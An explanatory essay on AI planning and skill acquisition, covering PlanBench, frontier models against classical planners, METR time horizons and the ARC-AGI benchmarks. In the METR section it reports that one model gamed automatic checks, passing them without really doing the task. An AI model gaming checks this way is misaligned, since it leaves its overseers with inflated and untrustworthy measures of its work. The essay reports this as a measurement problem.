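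Finding a plan is much harder than checking one. Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements and ten blocks in almost 59 million. Classical planners, such as the widely used Fast Downward, search through the possible states and use a rule of thumb to decide which to explore first. One such rule assumes that actions never make a true fact false, and estimates how many actions the goal would then need. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) found that this decades-old estimate ranked problems by the length of their shortest plans with a correlation of 0.93. The paper's own neural retrieval system, built for the same purpose, reached 0.40. Classical planners are therefore strong competition for language models, and they need no training data and run on an ordinary computer.

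### PlanBench and the disguised blocks

Subbarao Kambhampati, whose work on chains of thought Marcus relies on, turned this kind of problem into a test for language models. He built *PlanBench* (2022) with Karthik Valmeekam and others, using two domains from the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. One is Blocksworld, and the other is Logistics, in which vehicles deliver packages.

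PlanBench also contains disguised versions of both, in which misleading words or random strings replace the names of the actions, facts and objects. The renaming doesn't affect a classical planner, which never uses what the names mean. It shouldn't affect a language model that works from the preconditions and effects either, but a model that relies on what it learned from its training text about how people usually use blocks would do worse.

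Early language models did poorly on block puzzles. According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3 found the shortest plan for none of 600 Blocksworld problems with misleading names and for 3 of 600 with random ones. Finding the shortest plan is harder than finding a valid one, but GPT-3 also found fewer valid plans when the names changed.

In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the group tested o1, OpenAI's first family of models trained to write long chains of thought. It solved 247 of 600 disguised problems, a big improvement. Fast Downward solved all 600 in about one three-hundredth of the time on average.

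Kambhampati concluded that language models can't plan by themselves but can help with planning. His proposal, LLM-Modulo, pairs the model with an external checker, such as the program VAL. The model suggests a plan, the checker checks it for errors, and the model tries again using the errors found. The checker has to be a separate program because, as Debnath and colleagues note from earlier studies, asking a model to criticize its own plan doesn't reliably help. With a sound checker, no invalid plan gets through, but the loop can still run forever without producing a valid one.

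### Frontier models against classical planners

A later study, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), reached a very different result. The researchers generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, and have since extended the study to models from 2026. Corrêa and Seipp had helped write Scorpion Maidu, one of the planners in the comparison, so they had no obvious motive to favor the language models.

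Each model received the two PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per problem and no tools, so it couldn't call a planner or run a program. VAL checked every plan. The problems were far larger than PlanBench's, whose Blocksworld tasks have at most 5 blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. Here the Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps.

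Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 problems. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each problem. GPT-5 solved 205, and LAMA, an older planner that researchers often use as a baseline, solved 204. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 20. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 probably improved so much because it was trained on problems that require reasoning.

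They then replaced every name with a random string:

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, disguised | GPT-5 | GPT-5, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (robots painting a pattern) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
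| Rovers (planetary vehicles) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools, tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| All 360 | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

Gemini's lead of 11 depends on the choice of domains. It was 36 problems ahead in Childsnack and Spanner together and 25 behind in the other six. The three planners in the study also have different strengths, and taking the best one in each domain gives a total of 253 problems solved, more than Gemini. Chance matters too, since each model had only one try. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport problems with random names than with real ones, for no obvious reason. It is fairer to describe Gemini as about as good as the best planners than as better.

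Corrêa and colleagues observe that the models do best where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Spanner and Childsnack, one routine works at any problem size. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used a well-known method of putting every block on the table and then building the goal from scratch. The resulting plans are longer than necessary, but the method never gets stuck.

Sokoban has no such recipe. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, and the player has to look ahead. In Rovers, the plan has to divide waypoints, soil samples, photographs and radio transmissions among as many as 29 vehicles. Gemini solved 16 Rovers problems and LAMA solved 34. A plausible explanation is that the models are better at carrying out routines than at searching among alternatives, although this experiment can't prove it. GPT-5 produced a valid elevator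 plan of 1,729 steps, so length alone isn't the obstacle.

Disguising the problems hurt newer models less than it hurt GPT-3. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about 6% fewer problems when they were disguised, GPT-5 26% fewer and DeepSeek-R1 41% fewer. Gemini also wrote much longer chains of thought on the disguised problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

Gemini's chain of thought shows that it often recognized a disguised domain from its structure alone, for instance identifying a grid with things to push as Sokoban. It did this in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never in Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. Recognition could be part of the explanation. If it were, the disguise should have hurt more in the four domains Gemini didn't recognize, but it reduced the number of problems solved by seven in each group. This is decent evidence against simple recall, but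 all eight domains come from a public competition, and even a model that never names a domain may have trained on problems with the same structure.

Classical planners keep three advantages. They are sound, meaning that every plan they return is valid, and many are complete, meaning that they will find a plan if one exists and they have enough time and memory. A language model offers neither guarantee, though checking its plans with VAL makes up for the lack of soundness. Planners also need far less hardware. They typically run for seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory. Finally, classical planners are still far ahead when the task is to find a shortest plan and be sure that it is the shortest, which Corrêa and colleagues did not require because they accepted any valid plan.

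### Lower scores in other tests

Other researchers in 2026 still found that superficial changes to a problem could make language models plan worse. Debnath and colleagues renamed a growing share of the facts in Blocksworld problems and left the problems otherwise identical. The model's success rate fell from 67.5% with no facts renamed to 40% with all of them renamed. It never refused to answer, but it proposed more actions that were malformed or impossible at that point. The problems were small enough for a plain exhaustive search to solve.

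*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on PlanBench's 600 disguised Blocksworld problems. GPT-4o solved none, GPT-5.2 solved 6.2%, Claude 4.6 solved 60.5%, and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, solved 82%.

The figure for GPT-5.2 is hard to reconcile with Corrêa's results, in which the older GPT-5 solved 12 of 45 disguised Blocksworld problems, most of them far larger. The prompts differed, and the amount of reasoning allowed may have too. GLM-5 was also the best of these models at disguised Blocksworld but among the worst at Logistics, where it scored 23.2%. Whether a language model can plan therefore depends on the model, the domain and the prompt, and a low score from one setup is weak evidence of the best that model can do.

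Success in these tests is also only a partial answer to LeCun. PDDL specifies the preconditions and effects of every action, so the prompt contains a complete and perfect model of a very small world, and the language model only has to use it. LeCun's complaint is mostly that language models don't acquire such a model of the real world, where nobody writes down the effects of actions. But the results do count against the idea that a system trained to predict text can't keep track of consequences. To write a valid plan of several hundred steps in one attempt, a model must somehow track the state, even if it does so partly in its chain of thought.

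### Giving the search to a planner

If planners search better and language models understand ordinary language better, one can combine them. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes the template, a 2023 system called LLM+P. The language model turns an English description of the problem into a PDDL problem file, a classical planner does all the planning, and a last step translates the plan into English.

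The weak point is the translation. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that model-written PDDL usually follows the rules of the notation but captured the intended problem only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time on the Planetarium benchmark. A planner can't detect this kind of mistake, so if the file misdescribes the world, the planner will return a plan that is valid for the world as described.

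*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) tries to repair the translation by letting a model work on it as a programmer works on code. The model gets a short description of the task and has to write both PDDL files, including preconditions the description doesn't state. It can create and edit the files, and VAL rejects edits that break the notation. It can also run Fast Downward, and if the planner finds no solution, the model is shown why, for example that certain actions can never happen. A separate model call then compares the finished plan with the original description, without seeing the PDDL. In one domain, a robot arm moves rings between pegs. Models often left out the rule that a ring can't move while another is on top of it, so the planner pulled rings out from underneath. The separate check could catch this because it looked only at whether the plan made sense.

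PDDLCoder produced working plans for 89.6% of 106 problems from four domains set aside for testing, including the ring domain, which the researchers had invented. Asking the model directly for a plan worked for up to 74.5% of the problems. Laule's adaptations of earlier translation systems reached at most 45.3%, so using a planner with a bad translation worked less well than using no planner.

Jiang and colleagues got a similar benefit from a small model, with 8 billion weights, that they had trained to write PDDL problem files. Using Fast Downward as the planner, it solved 87.3% of the 600 disguised PlanBench problems, more than any of the much larger models that planned alone. Most of the improvement came from training. Of the model's files that a program could read, the planner could solve 9.7% before training and 80.1% after. Feeding the planner's error messages back to the model during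 use raised that only to 80.7%.

A language model can also write the planner. *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) keeps a collection of Python programs that each solve problems from one domain. It picks some of the better ones, asks GPT-4o to combine and improve them, measures the length of the resulting plans, and discards the worst programs. After several rounds, the best programs averaged 0.91 across eight domains on a measure that rewards short plans, compared with 0.93 for leading classical planners. Making a program cost $1.82 per domain, and the program then solved a new problem in about half a second without a language model. Having a model write a program that solves the puzzle also worked for the Tower of Hanoi.

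Marcus can fairly count these systems as hybrids. But they still need a domain that someone can state in PDDL or in a short description. According to *TESS* (2026), which presents a system for planning a robot's tasks, most of them handle only small classical problems and struggle with many objects.

### Plans at several levels

LeCun's harder demand is for hierarchical planning. In the classical version, hierarchical task networks, a person writes rules for breaking each kind of task into smaller ones. LeCun wants the system to learn the levels itself.

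Agents, meaning models that act repeatedly through a harness, do something that looks similar. Given a large programming job, such as moving a company's records to a new database, a typical agent works like this:

1. The model looks through the existing files and writes a list of subtasks, for instance to define the new tables, copy the customer records and then switch the website over.
2. It takes one subtask and asks the harness to edit files and run commands.
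3. The harness returns the output, including error messages and test results.
4. The model fixes what failed and runs the tests again. If it finds out that the list was wrong, because some records have no customer number, say, it changes the list.
5. In some harnesses the model can also hand a subtask to another copy of itself, which has its own context window and reports back when it finishes.

The list is a higher-level plan than the commands, and nobody wrote rules for making it. "Copy the customer records" doesn't specify which commands to use, just as the plan of LeCun's crêpe cook doesn't specify the path of the ladle. To that extent, agents have hierarchical plans, written in ordinary words.

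The resemblance ends when the agent acts. LeCun's design would discard bad actions without trying them. The coding agent mostly tries an action and checks the result, which works because it can undo an edit and run a test in seconds. A robot can't undo dropping a plate. For such cases LeCun relies on a learned world model, which a text list of subtasks doesn't provide.

### How long a task can be

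The most prominent measure of long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explained the measure by observing that agents often seemed to have the skill for each step but to fail at stringing many together, which is a problem of planning or something close to it.

METR collects software and reasoning tasks, records how long skilled people take over each, and lets agents try them. It then fits a curve to the agents' successes and failures:

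p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the value of t at which the chance is 50%.

METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts its 80% horizon at about 4 hours. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours, the two figures give b = 1, and the curve implies a success rate of 94% on a one-hour task and 20% on a 64-hour task. A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that one can leave the agent alone for 16 hours, since it fails half of tasks that long. The hours measure how long the tasks take a person, not how long the agent runs.

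METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 on a revised set of tasks, compared with every 109 days on the old set. The revision raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered those for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%.

The estimates for the best models are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's task set has few very long tasks, and for many of them METR had to guess how long a person would need. It considers estimates above 16 hours on this set unreliable.

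Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated by passing the automatic check without really doing the task. Counting those runs as failures gives the lowest estimate, and counting them as successes gives the highest. The estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, far more than the measured difference between many successive models.

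Two statistical studies examined how time horizons are estimated. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten, and early gains on the chart mean less than they seem to. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the effect of errors in the human times. A systematic error of plausible size would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but change the doubling time by less than 10%, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon.

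### Measurements since October 2026

In November 2026, METR published a new task set with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

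Models did badly on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that when models had to design new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

The other new evidence comes from work inside AI companies. OpenAI's September 2026 report found that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security. The November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents finished research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would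 take four to eight hours.

These figures put OpenAI's agents far below METR's working week. Using METR's curve with b = 1 and the middle of each range, both sets of figures imply a 50% horizon of just under one hour in March and roughly three hours in October, which is less than a tenth of a 40-hour week. But the implied doubling time is around four months, close to METR's. The calculation is rough, because researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, and b may not be 1 for this work.

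For tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, Naam finds a larger gap. He puts the horizon at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible assignments. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times longer. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast. Some of the gap arises because METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who already knows the code might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave part of the gap unexplained. Naam thinks the rest comes from the messiness of real work, which benchmarks leave out because they need tasks that a program can mark.

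### Foresight, or trying again

METR's long tasks could reward planning, but an agent can also complete them by trying things and correcting mistakes. On a task of 100 steps, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its mistakes will succeed 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37. An agent that gets each step right only 90% of the time will succeed 90% of the time if a test catches every failure and it can try each step up to three times, because all three tries fail on only one step in a thousand. Testing and retrying raise its success rate without giving it any more foresight.

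To work by trial and correction, an agent needs tests that catch its mistakes and actions it can undo. Programming usually provides both. The tasks where METR found the models weak lack such tests. For example, someone designing an evaluation has to judge in advance whether it will be useful, and gets no error message if it won't be. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's agents also still struggle to plan experiments, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people have to correct.

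Agents don't always do best on the tasks that are easiest to test. In OpenAI's breakdown, they succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users, which should be fairly easy to test. Something other than the lack of a test must be making the coding tasks hard.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* found that Astra's 50% horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes when it had to answer without writing any chain of thought. The estimate is loose because the tasks were different from METR's and Astra solved nearly all of them. But the gap between that horizon and a working week is so large that any planning Astra does before it starts writing can account for only a small part of its performance. The rest comes from its written reasoning, which may include a good deal of planning, and from what it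 learns by acting.

Success on long software tasks is therefore better evidence of trial and correction than of the hierarchical planning LeCun means. The agent still needs some plan, because retrying the wrong subtask doesn't help. Corrêa and colleagues' results are stronger evidence of planning in the strict sense, because their models had one attempt and no outside feedback. Their problems were artificial, though, and came with a full description of every action. A test on METR's tasks could separate the two explanations more cleanly if the agent couldn't run any code before submitting its work.

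## Learning unfamiliar tasks from little experience

In Chollet's tests, the solver gets a few worked examples, or a game without instructions, and must first work out the rules. A planner doesn't have to do this, because its PDDL file lists every action and its effects.

### Skill, priors and experience

Chollet measures intelligence by efficiency because developers can buy skill itself with built-in knowledge or training data. His formula gives these two a name each. What a system knows before it meets a task is its priors, and the data it gets from the task is its experience. The full formula averages over tasks and levels of skill. For a single task it comes down to roughly

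efficiency = difficulty / (priors + experience)

Difficulty means how far the test situations are from the ones in training. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 100 hands and the other after 10 million. The first is far more intelligent by this measure. If its engineers had written a strategy guide into it, its priors would be larger and the ranking might reverse.

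Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest program that would do a given job, and no general method can find that length. He designed his puzzles to control the quantities instead. The puzzles require only core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, simple geometry and counting, which Chollet and colleagues say children everywhere acquire, usually before the age of four. Each puzzle gives only a few examples, typically three, and has its own rule, so practice on other puzzles should help little.

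ARC Prize, the nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run contests around the puzzles, similarly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can match the learning efficiency of people. It rejects a popular definition of AGI as a system that can automate most economically valuable work. A company could build such a system by paying for data and training in one occupation after another, which Chollet would call buying skill. Both kinds of system could have the same effect on jobs, but if a new kind of work appeared, the one with bought skills would need another round of training, while AGI in Chollet's sense would learn the work about as fast as a person.

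### Two generations of grid puzzles

Chollet's original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. The average person solves one in about 30 seconds, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the newest version. Computers did badly for years. The program that won the first contest, in 2020, scored about 20% by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduced the examples. Language models grew enormously between 2019 and 2024, but size alone barely improved their scores. In March 2026, models that answered without first working through the problem still did poorly.

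In 2024, two ways of adapting to a puzzle while solving it finally raised scores. One was the long chain of thought in OpenAI's o1 and o3. The other was test-time training, which further adjusts a network's weights using each new puzzle's examples before the network answers. This method reached 53.5% in that year's contest.

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the grids, but a puzzle might now combine several rules, apply them in sequence, or depend on what a shape stands for. People need about five minutes per puzzle on average, and ARC Prize included only puzzles that at least two untrained testers had solved. The best AI score rose from 3% in May 2025 to 92.5% by July 2026.

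ARC Prize doubts that better learning explains all of that rise. Its best-known evidence is Gemini 3's unprompted use of ARC's colour code. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper also describes how a model could become so familiar with the puzzles. Because a program can check ARC answers, a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, train on the chains of thought that led to correct answers, and repeat the process. After millions of such puzzles, a hidden test puzzle will usually be close to one the model has practised on. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened with both versions, intentionally or not.

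Combining synthetic puzzles with test-time training works, though the evidence is circumstantial. NVIDIA's team used both to win the 2025 contest with a score of 24%, on a model with 4 billion weights. Under Chollet's formula, training on synthetic puzzles raises a system's priors, so the same score indicates less intelligence.

### Does solving a puzzle mean learning its rule?

*PotARCin* checks whether a model that produces the right grid can also use the rule behind it. For each of the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the model has to do five further things:

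- write a Python program that carries out the rule;
- judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows it;
- invent a new example;
- repair a corrupted example without changing too much of it;
- work backwards from an output grid to an input that would produce it.

Mitchell's team at the Santa Fe Institute, which built the test, gave it to five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The models produced the correct output grid for 63% to 89% of the puzzles, but passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58%. They passed all five tests on 1% to 8% of 50 new puzzles that the team made itself.

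Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 80% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The models also had one attempt at each test, mostly at low reasoning settings. Nobody gave all five tests to ordinary people, so we can't tell how far a human score would fall.

The researchers also looked at cases in which the model wrote a correct program but got one of the other tests wrong. If the model had applied its own rule, the program and the wrong answer would agree. On the 400 public puzzles, they agreed only 21% of the time. The researchers conclude that models often contradict a rule they have stated correctly. But each test ran in a new context window, so the model couldn't see its program while answering. It had to infer the rule again and may have inferred a different one.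 The result is good evidence that the models' grasp of a new rule is unreliable, but weaker evidence that they can't follow a rule once they have it.

### Refining one program at a time

Reasoning models weren't the only systems to improve on the grids. Chollet and colleagues call the refinement loop the central theme of 2025. It works on a single puzzle, and a typical version goes like this:

1. A language model proposes several programs that might turn the first grid of each example into the second.
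2. The harness runs every program on the examples and compares the results with the correct grids.
3. It gives the more promising programs back to the model, along with what they got wrong, and asks for better ones.
4. The cycle repeats until a program reproduces all the examples or the budget runs out. The harness then runs the best program on the test grid.

Jeremy Berman's system writes each program as a rule in ordinary English and improves the wording, while Eric Pang's writes programs in Python and builds a library of reusable pieces. Another system, SOAR, also trains its language model on the record of its searches.

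A refinement harness can raise scores substantially, but at a high cost. Gemini 3 Pro alone solved 31% of ARC-AGI-2 at $0.81 a puzzle. With a harness from the company Poetiq, it solved 54% at $31 a puzzle, 38 times the cost. Chollet and colleagues consider the remaining accuracy gap on the two grid benchmarks mostly an engineering problem, but they think closing the efficiency gap needs new scientific ideas.

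Refinement suits ARC because a program can be checked against each puzzle's examples. A program that fails them is certainly wrong, which gives the loop an error to correct. But more than one rule can fit the examples. *PotARCin* describes a puzzle of 3×3 grids in which the position of a grey cell determines the colour of its row. Someone who wrote software to generate more examples extended the rule to wider grids by dividing them into thirds. Other extensions also fit all the original examples, so checking against those examples can't show which one is right.

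Chollet has long favoured program search, which doesn't strictly need a neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a program that looks for the shortest rule that fits the examples, guided by hand-written pattern detectors. By their own measurement, it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with NVIDIA's winning network, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, against 24% for the network alone a year earlier. The two scores are only loosely comparable, because the running leaderboard and the final ranking use different hidden puzzles. Still, Marcus would predict such a gain from combining a neural solver with a symbolic one.

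### Networks with a few million weights

Other researchers instead trained neural networks on hardly any data. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, has 7 million weights, about 1/570 as many as NVIDIA's contest model, and never trains on general text. It starts with a rough answer and a separate set of numbers that serves as scratch space. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the scratch space several times, using the puzzle, the current answer and the scratch space itself, and then revises the answer. Like a long chain of thought, the repeated rounds let the network do more computation on a question. The model scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

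CompressARC starts each puzzle with 76,000 random weights and trains them on that puzzle alone, for about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Training rewards the network for reproducing the examples while storing as little information as possible, on the principle that the shortest description of the examples is probably the right rule. CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

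In September 2026 a somewhat larger network scored much higher. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million weights, trained from scratch on ARC puzzles in a little over four hours on one graphics processor. Cognizant had built it only to supply candidate answers to an evolutionary search, which worked less well than hoped. The company reported the 76% score itself, using public puzzles that anyone can study while designing a system. The same approach scored about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

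These networks show that a system can solve most of ARC-AGI-1 without the knowledge in billions of web pages, as Chollet intended. This doesn't show that they learn efficiently in general. Cognizant's engineers built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into the network and multiplied the training examples by transforming them. Both are priors for this one kind of task, so Chollet's argument that developers can produce skill by supplying priors applies here as much as to a chess program. All the small networks also do far worse on the harder puzzles.

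### Games without instructions

In March 2026 ARC Prize replaced the grids with games. An ARC-AGI-3 game has a board of 64×64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and some games have an undo button. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to explore, work out how the game responds, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Nothing on the board moves while the player thinks. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

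ARC-AGI-3's designers took several precautions against the practice effect they suspected in the earlier grid puzzles. They banned letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go". They treated two games as too similar if a single program that could play both was less than half as long as two separate programs. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones. The private games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones. Commercial models play 55 of the private games, called the semi-private set, and the other 55 are for the annual contest.

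| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| The solver gets | A few pairs of grids | A few pairs of grids | A game and no instructions |
| New demand | Infer a rule from examples | Combine several rules | Explore, find the goal, plan |
| Typical human time | 30 seconds a puzzle | 5 minutes a puzzle | 7 to 8 minutes a game |
| Score rewards | Correct grids | Correct grids | Few actions |

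The last row matters most for Chollet's definition because the player of a game decides how much experience to gather, and the number of actions measures it. Grid tasks give every solver the same examples, so only the answers vary.

### How the games are scored

For each level, the score compares the number of actions the player took, a, with a human baseline, h:

S = (h / a)²

If the baseline is 40 actions and a player needs 80, then S = (40/80)² = 0.25, or 25%. A player who needs 400 would get 1%. Without the square, the player who took 80 would get 50%, which the Foundation thought too generous to a system that tries everything. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking and calculating don't lower the score. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the baseline, which has little effect on scores because a player who finished at that point would get only 4%.

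The score for a level can rise to 115% for a player who beats the baseline. (The paper's printed formula would allow 132%, because it squares the cap as well, but its text says 115%.) Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, out of a total of 15. A player who matches the baseline on levels 1 to 3, takes twice as many actions on level 4 and never finishes level 5 gets

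(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25 + 0) / 15 = 47%

A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the player completed, so nobody can make up for an unfinished level by rushing through the others. But a player can make up for a slow level with a fast one. A player with 115% on the first four levels needs only 70% on the fifth for a full score, and can therefore use almost 20% more actions than the baseline on that level. So a player can score 99.9% without beating the baseline on every level. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

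The baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize tested in San Francisco without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Ten people tried each game once, with no instructions. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number finished.

### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40% and GPT-5.4 at 0.20%. The record later rose to 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.16% in July 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's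 earlier reasoning, using features that the model's developer built.

ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of harnesses. Before launch, researchers at Duke University built one while looking at three of the public games. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, it scored 0.0% either way. The harness contained its designers' solution to certain games, and that solution didn't carry over.

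The Provider Adapter, by contrast, handles long conversations of any kind and contains nothing about the games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper predicted that developers would build the most general harness ideas into their products, as they had done with chain of thought. The 99.9% score is therefore a reasonable measure of Astra with the features its users get. The 62.7% score is the one to compare with earlier models' scores, because ARC Prize gives every developer's model the same Standard harness.

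Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* is more suspicious, describing the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers. But OpenAI evidently isn't the only company with an adapter. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) lists scores of about 99.9% on the public games for both GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash with provider adapters. Those scores are self-reported, and ARC Prize rejects the public games as a measure of progress.

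Live Science also relays a Fortune report that a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave 98.6%, which became 99.9% on the published page. Two Stanford researchers saw the shifting figures as a sign that the company had rerun tests until the number looked best. In ARC Prize's own table, however, Astra scored 98.6% at its maximum reasoning setting and 99.9% at "high", so OpenAI probably replaced one score with the other. That was selective, but it changed little, because all six settings scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. The setting mattered far more in the Standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

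### Astra and the human testers

At its maximum setting, with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has worked out a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected that models might learn to finish the games but would need far more exploration than people.

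The human testers earned $5 for every game they finished and nothing extra for saving actions. Their median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, and they had to stop after 30. Astra had no limit on computing time between moves. People would probably need fewer actions than the human baseline if they had a day for each game and were rewarded for saving actions.

On the other hand, the baseline leaves out everyone who didn't finish the level. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten testers finished each game, not that a typical person finishes them all. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public set. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but the scoring formula makes one likely. Someone who finishes every level with 44% more actions than the baseline scores 48%, and someone who gives up on the last two of five levels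 can't score above 40%. The public games are easier, so even the 62.7% from the Standard harness is probably higher than an average tester would score on the private set.

In its best run, Astra cost about 27 times as much per game as a human tester. That run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, and the 62.7% run cost about $475 a game. Testers got $115 for a session of roughly nine games, or $12.78 a game before bonuses. ARC Prize adds that a brain uses about 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game, but that comparison is unfair to Astra because the price of running a model also covers hardware, staff and profit. The fee for a person's time is the better comparison, and the gap will shrink if prices for models keep falling.

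### What the score leaves out

Action efficiency measures only part of Chollet's formula, because it counts the experience a player gathers in the game but not the priors the player brought to it. A person has decades of life experience, and Astra was trained on a vast amount of text, which almost certainly includes a lot of writing about games and code for them. The designers hoped to make such knowledge useless by making the games new, but nobody has measured how new they are to a system trained on so much text.

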